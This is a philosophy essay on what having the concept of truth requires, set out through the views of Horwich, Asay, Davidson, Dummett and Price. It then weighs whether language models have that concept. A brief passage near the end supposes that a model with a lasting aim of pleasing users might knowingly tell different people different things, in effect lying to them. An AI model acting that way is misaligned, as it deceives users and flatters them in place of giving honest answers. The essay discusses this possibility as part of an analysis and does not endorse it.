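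The argument for this condition is its simplicity. If a person accepts the instances, that explains how she can endorse a theorem she has forgotten, or everything a friend said, and Horwich thinks there is nothing more to explain.

Copying can't be enough for having the concept of truth, because a person who knows no Hungarian could write down a Hungarian sentence, add the Hungarian for "is true if and only if", and write the sentence again. Wyatt describes a revised version from 2010 on which a thinker must accept the instances she understands, but only when she supposes that some things are true or that some schema of this form is valid. This presumably allows for a philosopher who doubts that anything is true but knows what it would be for something to be true. On the same supposition, the thinker must also accept that only propositions are true. Read strictly, that would deny the concept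 to Tarski, who applied "true" to sentences.

Wyatt also notes that, on Horwich's view, a thinker needs the concept of a proposition before she can have the concept of truth. Paul Boghossian, whom Asay cites, thinks the concept of a proposition presupposes the concept of truth. If Boghossian is right, nobody could acquire the two concepts in Horwich's order.

Matti Eklund has proposed a variant that he calls indeterminism. According to Wyatt, Eklund agrees that competence with the word or the concept requires only a disposition to accept all the instances of the schema, but denies that this singles out one property. Several properties fit the schema equally well, and nothing determines which of them a speaker attributes when she calls something true. Wyatt wonders whether any such properties exist, given Scharp's argument that nothing satisfies both directions of the schema. That is a problem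 for Eklund's account of the property. His condition for having the concept faces the same objections as Horwich's.

One of those objections relies on the liar paradox. Badici and Ludwig (2007), in *The Concept of Truth and the Semantics of the Truth Predicate*, imagine a language with two truth predicates, "true-1" and "true-2", each with its own copy of the schema. If the schema fixed their meaning, the two would mean the same, and swapping them would make no difference. Let A be the sentence "A is not true-1", which leads to a contradiction, as the ordinary liar does. Replacing "true-1" with "true-2" gives B, the sentence "A is not true-2". Badici and Ludwig think B causes no contradiction and even seems to be the right thing to say about A. If so, the predicates differ in meaning although their schemas match, and there must be more to understanding truth than accepting the schema.

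B also leads to the original contradiction. By the schema for "true-2", A is true-2 if and only if A is not true-1. B denies that A is true-2, so B amounts to the claim that A *is* true-1, and the contradiction follows by the schema for "true-1". We could restrict the schemas to prevent this, but excluding the instance responsible would make A harmless too. Horwich already excludes paradoxical instances, so this argument does little to undermine his view.

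Asay describes a community that is a harder case for Horwich. Its language has no truth predicate, so when its members agree with someone, they repeat her words. They can't endorse a remark they have forgotten, and to assert that there is at least one true sentence in Hegel, they have to recite all his sentences, joined by "or". Yet they may be expert physicists. They form beliefs, deny things and know the difference between describing the world and playing make-believe. Given "snow is white", "snow is green", "grass is green" and "grass is white", they would group "snow is white" with "grass is green". On Horwich's condition they lack the concept of truth, because they have no word that expresses it.

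Asay finds this implausible. We don't generally require people to have a word before we credit them with a concept, and Badici and Ludwig agree with him on this point. They point out that when a language acquires a new colour word, the word may express a concept that speakers already had.

Horwich could reply that the concept of truth exists so that we can generalise, and this community can't generalise about what people say. The word would give them some new thoughts, such as that everything Smart said last night was true. But it wouldn't give them their first idea of getting something right, because they already use that idea when they separate descriptions from make-believe. So the objection succeeds against the demand for a word, but it is less clear that it supports Asay's own view. The physicists are a convincing example because they do all these things besides having beliefs, and Asay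 thinks that having beliefs would be enough.

### Thinking anything at all

Asay holds that the concept of truth is the ability to have thoughts that are true or false, which he calls propositional thoughts. The thought that snow is white is propositional, but a mental image of white snow is not, because an image by itself is neither true nor false.

Asay's main argument starts from how easily we move between "it is true that snow is white" and "snow is white". We can't learn snow's colour from most facts about the sentence "snow is white", such as the fact that it is three words long. Asay explains this ease by saying that the thought that snow is white and the thought that it is true that snow is white are the same thought. Nobody can assert one and deny the other without contradiction, and imagining a world where snow is white already means imagining one where it is true that snow is white.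 Nobody can say what "it is true that" adds to the thought about snow, whereas anyone who can think that Lois Lane loves Superman and that she loves Clark Kent can easily see a difference between those two thoughts.

The thought that it is true that snow is white requires the concept of truth, if any thought does. If this thought is the same as the thought that snow is white, then thinking that snow is white also requires the concept, and by the same reasoning so does every other propositional thought.

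Asay says the concept of truth belongs to the structure of a thought, so a thought can use the concept without being *about* truth. Similarly, someone who thinks that snow is white and grass is green uses the concept of conjunction without thinking about conjunction. The concept of truth, on his view, distinguishes thinking that snow is white from merely having ideas of snow and whiteness. Thinking that the *sentence* "snow is white" is true is a different thought, he says, because it is about a sentence.

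Wyatt raises several problems for this argument. The simplest is that even if the two thoughts are the same, this doesn't settle whether they contain the concept of truth. Asay concludes that the plain thought contains it, but we could equally conclude that the thought with "it is true that" does not, and that the extra words contribute nothing.

Asay's partial answer is that the concept must contribute to some thoughts. For example, "true" adds something to "to assert a thought is to present it as true", since we can also present a thought merely as worth considering. But this shows only that some thoughts contain the concept. A thought about assertion is a rather special case, and it gives us no reason to think that a thought about snow contains the concept too.

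Wyatt also derives a contradiction from Asay's view. Asay holds that every thought has a hidden "it is true that" at the front, so the thought that mountains are solid has the structure [it is true that][mountains are solid]. He also holds that this is the same thought as the thought that it is true that mountains are solid. But by the first claim, that thought has the structure [it is true that][it is true that][mountains are solid]. One thought then has two different structures, and repeating the step gives it as many as we like. To avoid the contradiction, Asay has to give up one of these claims, and his argument needs both.

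Wyatt also objects to the claim that the concept of truth is an ability. The thought that London is a city is true. But if we combine the concepts of London and of a city with somebody's ability to hammer nails, the result is neither true nor false. Wyatt thinks the same would happen with the ability to have propositional thoughts, so a thought containing that ability could not be true or false either.

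Wyatt suggests that instead of claiming that the concept of truth is part of every thought, Asay could claim that we exercise our mastery of the concept whenever we have a thought. This avoids the problem of the nails and still implies that every thinker has the concept. "Mastery" may be too strong a word for Asay, who suggests that a thinker could possess the concept long before mastering it. The bigger difficulty, as Wyatt says, is that the repaired claim needs a new argument, because the one from "it is true that" doesn't establish it.

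Asay has another argument that the concept of truth is basic. Some concepts depend on others, as the concept of a student depends on the concept of a person, and the chain has to stop somewhere. He thinks it stops with concepts that are very general and connect with many others. Truth qualifies, on his view, because it applies to claims about anything and connects with belief, knowledge and assertion. Wyatt replies that truth is much less general than existence or identity, since only things like propositions can be true, while everything is identical to itself. Horwich can also explain why truth is as general as it is, since a word for endorsing whatever one's guru said last night has to work for any subject the guru might have chosen.

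None of this refutes Asay's conclusion, but it leaves the community without a truth predicate as almost the only support for it, and the members of that community can do much more than think.

### Knowing that one can be wrong

Davidson also believed that there is no thought without the concept of truth. Asay thinks that infants, and perhaps many animals, have propositional thoughts, and infers that they have the concept. But Davidson thought that the concept is too demanding for creatures without language, and inferred that they have no thoughts.

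Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken, which means grasping the contrast between true and false belief. He thought that this contrast arises only when people interpret one another's speech. Suppose a traveller has worked out that a certain word in the local language means "goat", and a shepherd says it while pointing at a distant sheep. Perhaps the word covers sheep as well, or perhaps the shepherd has misjudged the animal. If the traveller never allowed for mistakes, she would soon be unable to make sense of anybody, so she has to distinguish what speakers take to be true from what is true. On Davidson's view, a creature that interprets nobody has no occasion to draw this distinction, and therefore has no beliefs.

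"Rational Animals" (1982) adds an argument from surprise. Someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, then empties it and finds none. Her surprise, as Davidson understands the word, includes recognizing that what she had believed was false. He held that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. A loud noise can startle an animal without the animal thinking about what it previously thought.

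The obvious objection is that animals seem to have beliefs. Davidson discusses an example from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the dog's behaviour doesn't settle whether it thinks of the oak in that way. He also doubted that a creature could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

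But uncertainty about what a dog believes doesn't show that it believes nothing. Parents are often unsure exactly what a two-year-old believes about the moon. Being mistaken also seems to require less than understanding that one is mistaken. Malcolm's dog is mistaken, which explains why it is barking at an empty tree. Davidson would answer that describing the dog this way is a convenient way to predict its behavior, much as someone ignorant of engineering might say that a missile wants to hit its target. He may be right, but he needs an argument that doesn't already assume that believers must be able to think about their own beliefs. The argument from surprise comes close to assuming this.

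Infants raise the same difficulty. Asay quotes the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who suggests that from birth, and perhaps earlier, infants compare what they expected with what happens. He thinks this could give them an implicit understanding of truth and falsity long before they can speak. Asay also cites work by Olivier Mascaro and Olivier Morin on children aged two to five, which found that children can represent falsity from a very young age.

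The false-belief test sets a higher standard. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put a sweet in a box and leave. Someone then moves the sweet to a cupboard, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Younger children tend to choose the cupboard, where the sweet is, and children usually start to pass at around four. Two philosophers suggested to Asay that children acquire the concept of truth at this point, because attributing a false belief to someone requires recognising that the belief isn't true. He agrees that passing the test requires the concept but thinks children have it earlier. Before they are four, they already disbelieve some of what they hear and attribute beliefs to other people. In his view, they become more skilled with other people's perspectives at four.

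Infants and dogs are good evidence against Davidson's claim that a creature must understand error to have beliefs, but they are no evidence against the more modest claim that it must understand error to have the *concept of truth*. Someone who accepts only the modest claim can agree that Malcolm's dog has a belief about the cat and still deny that the dog ever thinks of a belief as false. Barsalou's infants are a less clear case. An infant whose expectation fails may just form a new one without thinking that the old one was false, but the difference between replacing an expectation and thinking it false may not be sharp.

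### Knowing what assertion is for

An argument in Dummett's "Truth" (1959) raises the same issue as Nora's trays. Someone could learn a board game's starting position, its permitted moves and which final positions count as a win for each player, without ever discovering that the players are *trying* to win. Dummett imagines a variant of chess in which each player tries to be checkmated. It would be a completely different game, although the moves and the classification of final positions would be the same as in ordinary chess.

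He thought that truth is like winning a game. A complete account of when each sentence is true would sort the sentences correctly, but it would leave out part of the concept of truth, which is that we aim to say what is true when we make assertions. So even if Nora sorted every card correctly by checking the facts, she might have no idea why anyone should prefer to assert the statements in the left tray.

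The comparison with chess understates Dummett's point in one respect. We can reverse the aim of chess and keep the same list of final positions, but what speakers aim at in making assertions helps settle what their sentences mean, and so which of them are true. If a community began to say "it is raining" only on dry days, and its members relied on one another's statements as before, we would soon conclude that in their language the sentence means that it is dry.

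A speaker can meet Dummett's condition without being sincere every time, because the condition concerns what the speaker understands about assertion. Liars assert things without aiming at truth, but they rely on their listeners' belief that they are aiming at it. Similarly, an uncle who loses at chess on purpose to please his niece relies on her belief that he is trying to win. His choice doesn't change the object of the game, and both he and the liar understand the aim they have abandoned.

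Davidson raised a deeper objection in "Truth Rehabilitated" (2000). People can collect more evidence and check their calculations, but they can never be certain which of their beliefs are true. He saw no point in calling truth a goal if we can neither see it in advance nor recognise it when we have reached it. Richard Rorty similarly argued that aiming at truth is no different in practice from aiming at justification.

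But people aim at things they can never confirm. A woman who leaves money for her great-grandchildren's education aims at something that would happen after her death. Aiming at truth also differs in practice from aiming at justification, because it changes how a speaker judges his past assertions. Suppose Ben repeats a reliable witness's report that a coin landed heads, and then sees that it landed tails. He will stop saying "heads" whichever aim he has. If he cares only about justification, he can still regard his earlier assertion as entirely successful, since he had good grounds when he made it. If he aims at truth, he will think he was wrong, though not to blame.

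Dummett's comparison suggests that a thinker must know that assertion aims at truth, not only have that aim, but this knowledge need not involve the word "true". Asay's physicists hold that one should believe that there are electrons only if there are electrons, and they hold the same about everything else they discuss. They can't sum this up as a rule about truth because they lack the word. But if they apply the same standard to their assertions, it would be odd to say that they don't know what assertion is for.

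### Finding fault in disagreement

In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), Price imagines conversation without this aim. His speakers, the Mo'ans, use sentences only to express their opinions. They criticise people for saying what they don't believe or for lacking good grounds, but not merely for being wrong. Suppose Ana tells them that the bridge is closed and Ben tells them that it is open. If both are sincere, and each heard it from a normally reliable neighbour, the Mo'ans see nothing to object to. They treat the difference between Ana and Ben like that between two diners who want different dishes.

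Price argues that these speakers lack the norm of truth, by which it is incorrect to assert something that is not so, however good the speaker's grounds. Among people who follow this norm, a disagreement means that somebody is wrong, which gives them a reason to argue and look for more evidence. This is the friction in his title, and it is convenient because a community does better when its members pool what they know.

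People who find mistakes when they disagree aren't necessarily following this norm. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) describes two diners who agree to leave a 12 per cent tip but then disagree about how much that is. If both did the sum in their heads, at least one of them has made a mistake. A Mo'an could criticise a diner for skipping a step, because that diner would lack good grounds, but wouldn't take the difference between the two answers as itself a sign that something had gone wrong. To test for Price's norm, we need a case like the bridge, where both parties have done everything right and still can't both be correct.

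A deflationist may object that the schema already provides the norm. Kolbel gives a short argument that would support this in *Faultless disagreement*. Suppose A believes that *p* and B believes that not-*p*. If *p*, then by the schema it is not true that not-*p*, so B believes something that is not true. If not-*p*, then it is not true that *p*, so A believes something that is not true. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. If that conclusion followed from the schema alone, Price's speakers could acquire the norm just by adopting a word that obeys the schema.

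The last step is the weak point, because the schema establishes only that "one of them believes something that is not true". To call that a mistake, we must already regard believing what isn't true as a fault, and Kolbel himself says the argument rests on two commitments, of which the schema is only one. A Mo'an could follow all the reasoning and still see no fault in either belief. Price thinks that Mo'ans could use a truth predicate based only on the schema just to register agreement, much as a diner says "same for me". This also counts against Horwich's condition, because a Mo'an could accept every instance of the schema.

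Taste is a more serious problem for Price. Many people see no fault on either side when one person finds rhubarb delicious and another doesn't, yet both may say their own opinion is true. They clearly have the concept of truth, so Price's condition can't require a thinker to find fault in every disagreement. The condition is more plausible if it requires her to find fault in at least some disagreements, for instance over bridges and tips, which the speakers Price describes never do.

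The condition also seems to require other people to disagree with. Yet a castaway alone on an island can discover that the stream he thought was to the north is to the south, and think that he was wrong. Price might treat this as the castaway's disagreement with his earlier self. But then what matters is regarding a belief as mistaken, whoever holds it, and this attitude is just easiest to see when people argue with each other.

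Price holds that "that's true" and "that's false" express approval and disapproval. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) agrees that speakers use the concept of truth to respond to one another's assertions, but it builds on Robert Brandom's analysis of assertion to argue that they are acknowledging or refusing to acknowledge a speaker's communicative authority. On this account, when Ben tells Ana "that's not true", he is roughly refusing to let her word settle whether the bridge is closed. A group could also withhold authority because of a speaker's rank or reputation, so withholding it is evidence of a concept of truth only if the group would restore it on finding that she was right about the bridge.

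### What would count as evidence

Some thinkers meet some of the five conditions but not others. Malcolm's dog probably has the concept of truth on Asay's view but lacks it on Davidson's. A Mo'an who has learned the word "true" could meet Horwich's condition but not Price's, and the reverse could hold for the physicists who lack the word. Nora's sorting is not enough to meet any of the conditions, unless she sorts by judging what the statements say, which would be enough for Asay's.

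| Condition | Evidence for having the concept | Evidence against | Thinkers without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent use** (Horwich, Eklund) | Accepts instances of the schema that she understands, without needing an argument | Rejects ordinary instances, or merely copies the pattern | Lack the concept, because they have no word for truth |
| **Propositional thought** (Asay) | Has any belief, guess or supposition that is true or false | Has images and sensations but no thoughts that could be true or false | Infants have it, and perhaps many animals |
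| **Grasp of error** (Davidson) | Recognises that an earlier belief was false, or interprets a speaker as mistaken | Adjusts when things go wrong but never regards a belief as false | Lack it, and for Davidson also lack beliefs |
| **Aim of assertion** (Dummett) | Regards a false assertion as a failure even if the grounds for it were good | Sorts statements correctly but sees no reason to assert the true ones | Make no assertions, so give no evidence of this kind |
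| **Fault in disagreement** (Price) | Concludes that someone is wrong when two sincere, well-informed people disagree about a matter of fact | Criticises only insincerity and poor grounds | Don't take part in the practice that Price describes |

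## Arguments for and against crediting language models with the concept

Most philosophers who write about language models ask whether a model has beliefs, means anything by its words, or cares whether its output is true, but few ask whether it has the concept of truth. Answers to the first three questions bear on the fourth only if we add a further premise, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

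### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024) that language models are indifferent to truth. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. In "Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential" (2024), Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

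As Fisher describes it, the argument comes to this:

1. A speaker who has no attitude towards the truth of what it says is indifferent to its truth.
2. A language model has no attitude towards the truth of what it says.
3. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth.
4. So what a language model says is bullshit.

Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters want to deceive people about what they are doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit with that intention "hard" and bullshit without it "soft", and their argument depends only on the soft kind.

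Premise 1 is doubtful, because indifference may itself be an attitude. A diner who would be equally happy with either of two wines is indifferent between them, but it would be odd to say the same of her chair. Fisher grants the premise for the sake of argument. Her main objection is that a thing without intentions doesn't normally count as saying anything. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If a model has no attitudes, it is not a speaker, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

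Fisher therefore proposes a definition for machines. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question with something true or false without having assessed whether it is true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT gave a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. In November it replied to the same question that there was no record of one. The change may not have lasted, since other users could still get false stories, but the second reply illustrates what a model that checked its output might do. By Fisher's definition, a model that checks its answer is not bullshitting, even if its sources are poor and the answer is false.

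A machine can check whether its outputs are accurate without having the concept of truth. Suppose a talking clock compares its time with a radio signal before each announcement and stays silent if they differ. It is no longer a bullshitter, but nobody would say that it thinks of anything as true. A politician who doesn't care whether his claims are true still has the concept. So even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that language models are indifferent to truth, that alone doesn't show that models lack the concept.

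Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* (2026) that language models have no concept of truth, because training rewards prediction and not assertion. He says a model therefore cannot disregard truth the way human bullshitters do. Bullshitters understand the standard they ignore, in his view, and could speak truthfully if they wished.

This reason is too weak by itself. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, and we have the concept of truth anyway. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that a program could predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha criticises, adds that developers later reward models for true answers. Mácha replies that the most likely words often make a false statement. For example, the myth that people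 use only 10 per cent of their brains appears in print much more often than the correction.

But a good predictor also has to predict the correction when the text is a neurology textbook. Training alone doesn't settle whether it does this by tracking truth or by tracking only what neurologists write. Anyone who argues from indifference needs experiments to show that nothing inside the model both tracks truth and affects its output.

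### Whether models represent propositions

Mácha's main argument concerns what a model can represent:

1. A system that is to produce only truths must represent truth.
2. To represent truth, it must represent the things that are true or false, namely propositions.
3. Current language models do not represent propositions.
4. So they do not represent truth, and they will go on producing falsehoods even if their training texts contain none.

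A thinker that can't represent anything as true can hardly think that something is true, so it seems to lack the concept of truth. Premise 3 is the difficulty with this argument.

Mácha supports this view with model-editing experiments. In one, researchers corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, so that it answered "Windhoek". The model then became less likely to give "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. He concludes that a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place, so changing one disturbs others. He defines a proposition as a distinct unit that has a truth value, that one can find and modify independently, and that training or design links to a checkable state of affairs (or to a reliable substitute, such as a curated database).

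Human memory may not pass this test. Someone who memorises a new PIN can start to misremember her old one, but nobody concludes that she never represented the old one. Mácha says he is following philosophers such as Frege and Stalnaker, who define propositions by their role as the things people believe and the things that are true or false. But that role doesn't require a separate place for each proposition, so his demand for independent units goes beyond the tradition he cites.

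The argument therefore works only if "proposition" changes its meaning between premises 2 and 3. If propositions must be independent units, premise 3 is probably right, but premise 2 is doubtful, because people seem to represent truth without such units. If they need only play the traditional role, premise 2 is plausible and premise 3 is an open question. Mácha grants that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers), and he cites studies that report truth-related directions in a model's activations. His remedy, which he calls speculative, is to give each simple proposition its own vector. This might well make models easier to correct, but it doesn't follow that current models lack the concept of truth.

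Mácha's second argument, directed at Chalmers, uses Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson thought that we can treat a creature as having beliefs only if we can interpret most of them as true and consistent by our own standards. If, according to a traveller's translation, a shepherd believes that goats are made of glass and that it is always midnight, the translation is most likely wrong. Mácha claims that language models produce so many falsehoods that no interpretation could make them mostly right. They would then have no beliefs and, on Davidson's view, no concept of truth either.

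Chalmers answers that people also get many things wrong, and that models are consistently right on many questions. Mácha finds the comparison misleading because a person's mistake occurs within a system of beliefs that can justify and correct one another, while a model produces its true and false sentences by the same statistical process. But a person's visual system also produces accurate perceptions and illusions by the same process, and we still credit her with beliefs about what she sees.

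Applying Davidson's principle of charity to a model requires counting how many of its claims are true, and Mácha doesn't provide such a count. It would have to include mundane claims, such as that trees grow and need water, because these make up most of the background agreement Davidson describes. A model that invents court cases but is right about trees, kettles and the days of the week could still pass. The next section describes how researchers measure truthfulness, though they usually choose harder questions than these.

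### Words without intentions

The argument of Hattiangadi and Schoubye that model outputs are meaningless runs as follows:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If they are right, no word in a model's output expresses anything, so the word "true" does not express the concept of truth.

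In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example for premise 1, Sita sees a baseball bat in the window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and her listeners naturally suppose she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so the meaning of "bat" seems to depend on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think speakers need to be aware of such intentions. Even a child who has no idea what a linguistic convention is can have them.

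Mandelkern and Linzen think that a word's history of use can give it its reference. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (Gödel did). When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Models also get their words from people who use them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that someone who borrows a word must intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to an aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention would be very slight, and that nobody has shown that models can't have it. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2.

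One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true only of the initial encoding. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the model updates a word's vector using the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" has a different vector after "the cave was dark and a" than after "the cricketer picked up his".

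Their more general reason, which is harder to answer, is that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. The same type of program can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in the numbers seems to indicate that they represent words, let alone bats. But the firing of neurons, considered by itself, also has many possible interpretations. Philosophers disagree about what gives a brain state its content, and we can't tell whether a model's states have content without relying on some answer to that question.

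Showing that a model's outputs are meaningless would not show that the model lacks the concept of truth. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who knows no French but recites French sentences from their sound. The sentences may mean nothing when he recites them, but he still has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that models cannot acquire concepts from their training data. That claim, if true, would be enough to show that models lack the concept of truth, along with every other concept, without the argument about meaning.

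### Inference and commitment

Some philosophers think a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, to mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use this idea to argue that a language model's words can have meaning without any contact with the things they stand for.

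The idea extends naturally to truth, although this is an inference from claims about other words. A model disposed to infer "it is true that *p*" from *p*, and vice versa, would mean *true* by "true" and would come close to meeting Horwich's condition.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that very simple devices have the right pattern. An AND-gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. This matches the logic of "and", but the gate may only be switching on a light. The objection is even stronger for truth. Putting "it is true that" in front of a claim doesn't change its truth value, so a plain wire, which outputs whatever it receives, has the same pattern. The pattern is evidence of a concept only if the things that fit it are already claims or thoughts. An inferentialist therefore also has to address Mácha's question.

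*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* ties truth for models to consensus and commitment. Consensus is a poor standard for truth, because everyone in a room may agree that an unseen coin landed heads when it landed tails.

Commitment is a more promising basis for crediting models with the concept. On Brandom's account of assertion, a speaker who asserts that the bridge is closed takes on a responsibility to defend the claim and to withdraw it if someone shows that the bridge is open. Speakers who hold themselves to this responsibility come close to what Dummett and Price require. With a model, though, the user may be the one enforcing it, as the owner of a slow clock resets the clock. To support the inferentialist, tests would have to show that a model withdraws claims because of evidence and not merely because a user insists.

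### Representing the world

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument is partly favourable:

1. A system's internal states represent the world, truly or falsely, if they meet the conditions that leading theories set for representation.
2. The activations of language models meet those conditions.
3. So language models represent the world.
4. Having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act, and the evidence that models have these is inconclusive.
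5. So it remains open whether language models have beliefs.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to label each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the activations carry information about the board.

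A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations to change what was on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein think this meets a second condition, that representations must affect behaviour.

They consider three further conditions. First, the system must reason with its representations in familiar ways. The model played just as well from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. Second, the representations must share the structure of what they represent. After seeing numerical colour codes matched only with names of reds, the earlier model GPT-3 could match codes with names of blues, which suggests that it grasped how colours are related. Third, something like evolution must have selected the representations, and training does this by keeping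 settings that reduce prediction errors.

The editing experiment is good evidence that Othello-GPT has internal states that are about a board and can be wrong about it, although other researchers think the model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to a degree.

If the activations represent a black disc on a square that is actually empty, the model is in a false state, so it has something that can have or lack the *property* of truth. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents any of its states *as* false. Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim that it does, because their subject is belief. On Asay's account, having propositional thoughts would be enough to have the concept of truth, but a representation of 64 coloured squares seems more like an image or a map than a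 thought. On the other accounts of the concept, the board representation would not be enough even if it were a thought.

In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether belief requires a model to tag sentences systematically as true or false and to use the tag in deciding what to output. They do not fully answer the question, and they report that researchers disagree about whether existing studies have found such a tag. A tag that guided what a model asserts would be much better evidence that it has the concept of truth than an internal representation of a game board would be. But the tag would have to track truth itself, not something that usually accompanies it, such as appearing in an encyclopedia.

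The evidence about action also bears on whether language models have the concept of truth. Coding agents, which are built on language models, write software, test it and revise it when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent believed its code would work and found out that it didn't. This looks like surprise in Davidson's sense, but the agent may only be replacing one attempt with another, which was also the difficulty with infants.

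Models are also unstable. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and it is hard to credit anyone with a belief that comes and goes like this. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Alternatively, a model might have a lasting aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing all of them. Its instability would then be evidence of lying, and also fairly good evidence that it has the concept of truth, because liars, unlike bullshitters, have to keep track of what is true.

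### Answering questions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the most generous view. Goldstein and Levinstein describe their 2025 argument as a direct one, which does not go through theories of representation:

1. Language models answer questions and make suggestions.
2. Only something with beliefs and desires can do that.
3. So language models have beliefs and desires.

The argument does not mention truth, but one could extend it. Models also answer questions about whether a claim is true, and answering them presumably requires the concept of truth.

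This starting point has some merit, since we don't inspect a stranger's brain before accepting that she understood our question about the trains. But "answer" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a talking clock answers when someone presses its button to find out the time, so premise 2 is false. In the strong sense, answering involves understanding the question and meaning the reply. Premise 2 is then plausible, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject premise 1.

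Unlike the clock, models can handle a wide range of questions, including ones nobody has asked before. This makes it more tempting to credit them with the concept in the strong sense, and experiments with new questions could help Cappelen and Dever. If a model's answers about truth held up in unfamiliar cases, especially where what is true differs from what the evidence supports and from what most people believe, it would be harder to explain those answers without crediting the model with understanding. One or two well-chosen replies would not be enough, since its training data may contain similar ones.

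### Whether the distinction applies to learned systems

All these arguments assume that we can ask of a model, as of a person, both whether its outputs are true and whether it has the concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever warned in a 2021 book that theories devised for humans may not fit artificial systems. Perhaps the distinction between the concept of truth and the property of being true doesn't carry over to models.

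One view is that the conditions for having the concept of truth are the same for language models as for any other thinker. Goldstein and Levinstein's method suggests this view, although they apply the method to belief and representation. They take conditions that philosophers developed for minds in general and check whether a model meets them. The same procedure works for the concept of truth, with the conditions of Horwich, Asay, Davidson, Dummett and Price. This avoids inventing a special standard for machines, which might be too strict or too lenient. It requires experimental evidence that models have states that are true or false, and that something in the model treats those states as true or false. Othello-GPT provides some evidence of such states, but none that anything in the model treats them as true or false.

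A sceptic may answer that only the reader has the concept of truth, because a model's output is just text that readers interpret, with no thinker behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who finds the trail may read it as a sentence and even wonder whether it is true, but the ant has said nothing. They think we treat the outputs of models in the same way, by pretending that a competent speaker produced them.

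But if a language model is not a thinker, it lacks the concept of truth, as the ant and the clock do, and the distinction between concept and property still holds. That distinction would fail only if there were no fact about whether our words for minds apply to models, a possibility that Goldstein and Levinstein mention and set aside.

Experiments also can't fully test the sceptic's position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But the texts would match only if the world they describe had the same patterns as ours. If "cat" meant *dog* in English*, its speakers would need to live among dogs that purr. A person raised there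 might have a brain just like an English speaker's, and many philosophers would say that the two brains represent different animals. So the example shows that internal structure alone doesn't determine what a model represents, which may be true of people as well. Experiments can make the sceptic's view less attractive by finding states that carry information about the world and guide what the model produces, but they can't refute someone who holds that no such state could be a thought.

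The remaining answer is that the distinction is a matter of degree. Someone who has the concept of truth can endorse a forgotten theorem, keep "true" apart from "justified" and withdraw a refuted claim, among other things. In people these abilities usually occur together. A model may learn some and not others, because training rewards each only where it helps with prediction or with pleasing the raters. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that models that have learned that A is B sometimes fail to infer that B is A. A model might likewise infer "it is true that *p*" from *p* easily, but be unreliable at the reverse inference.

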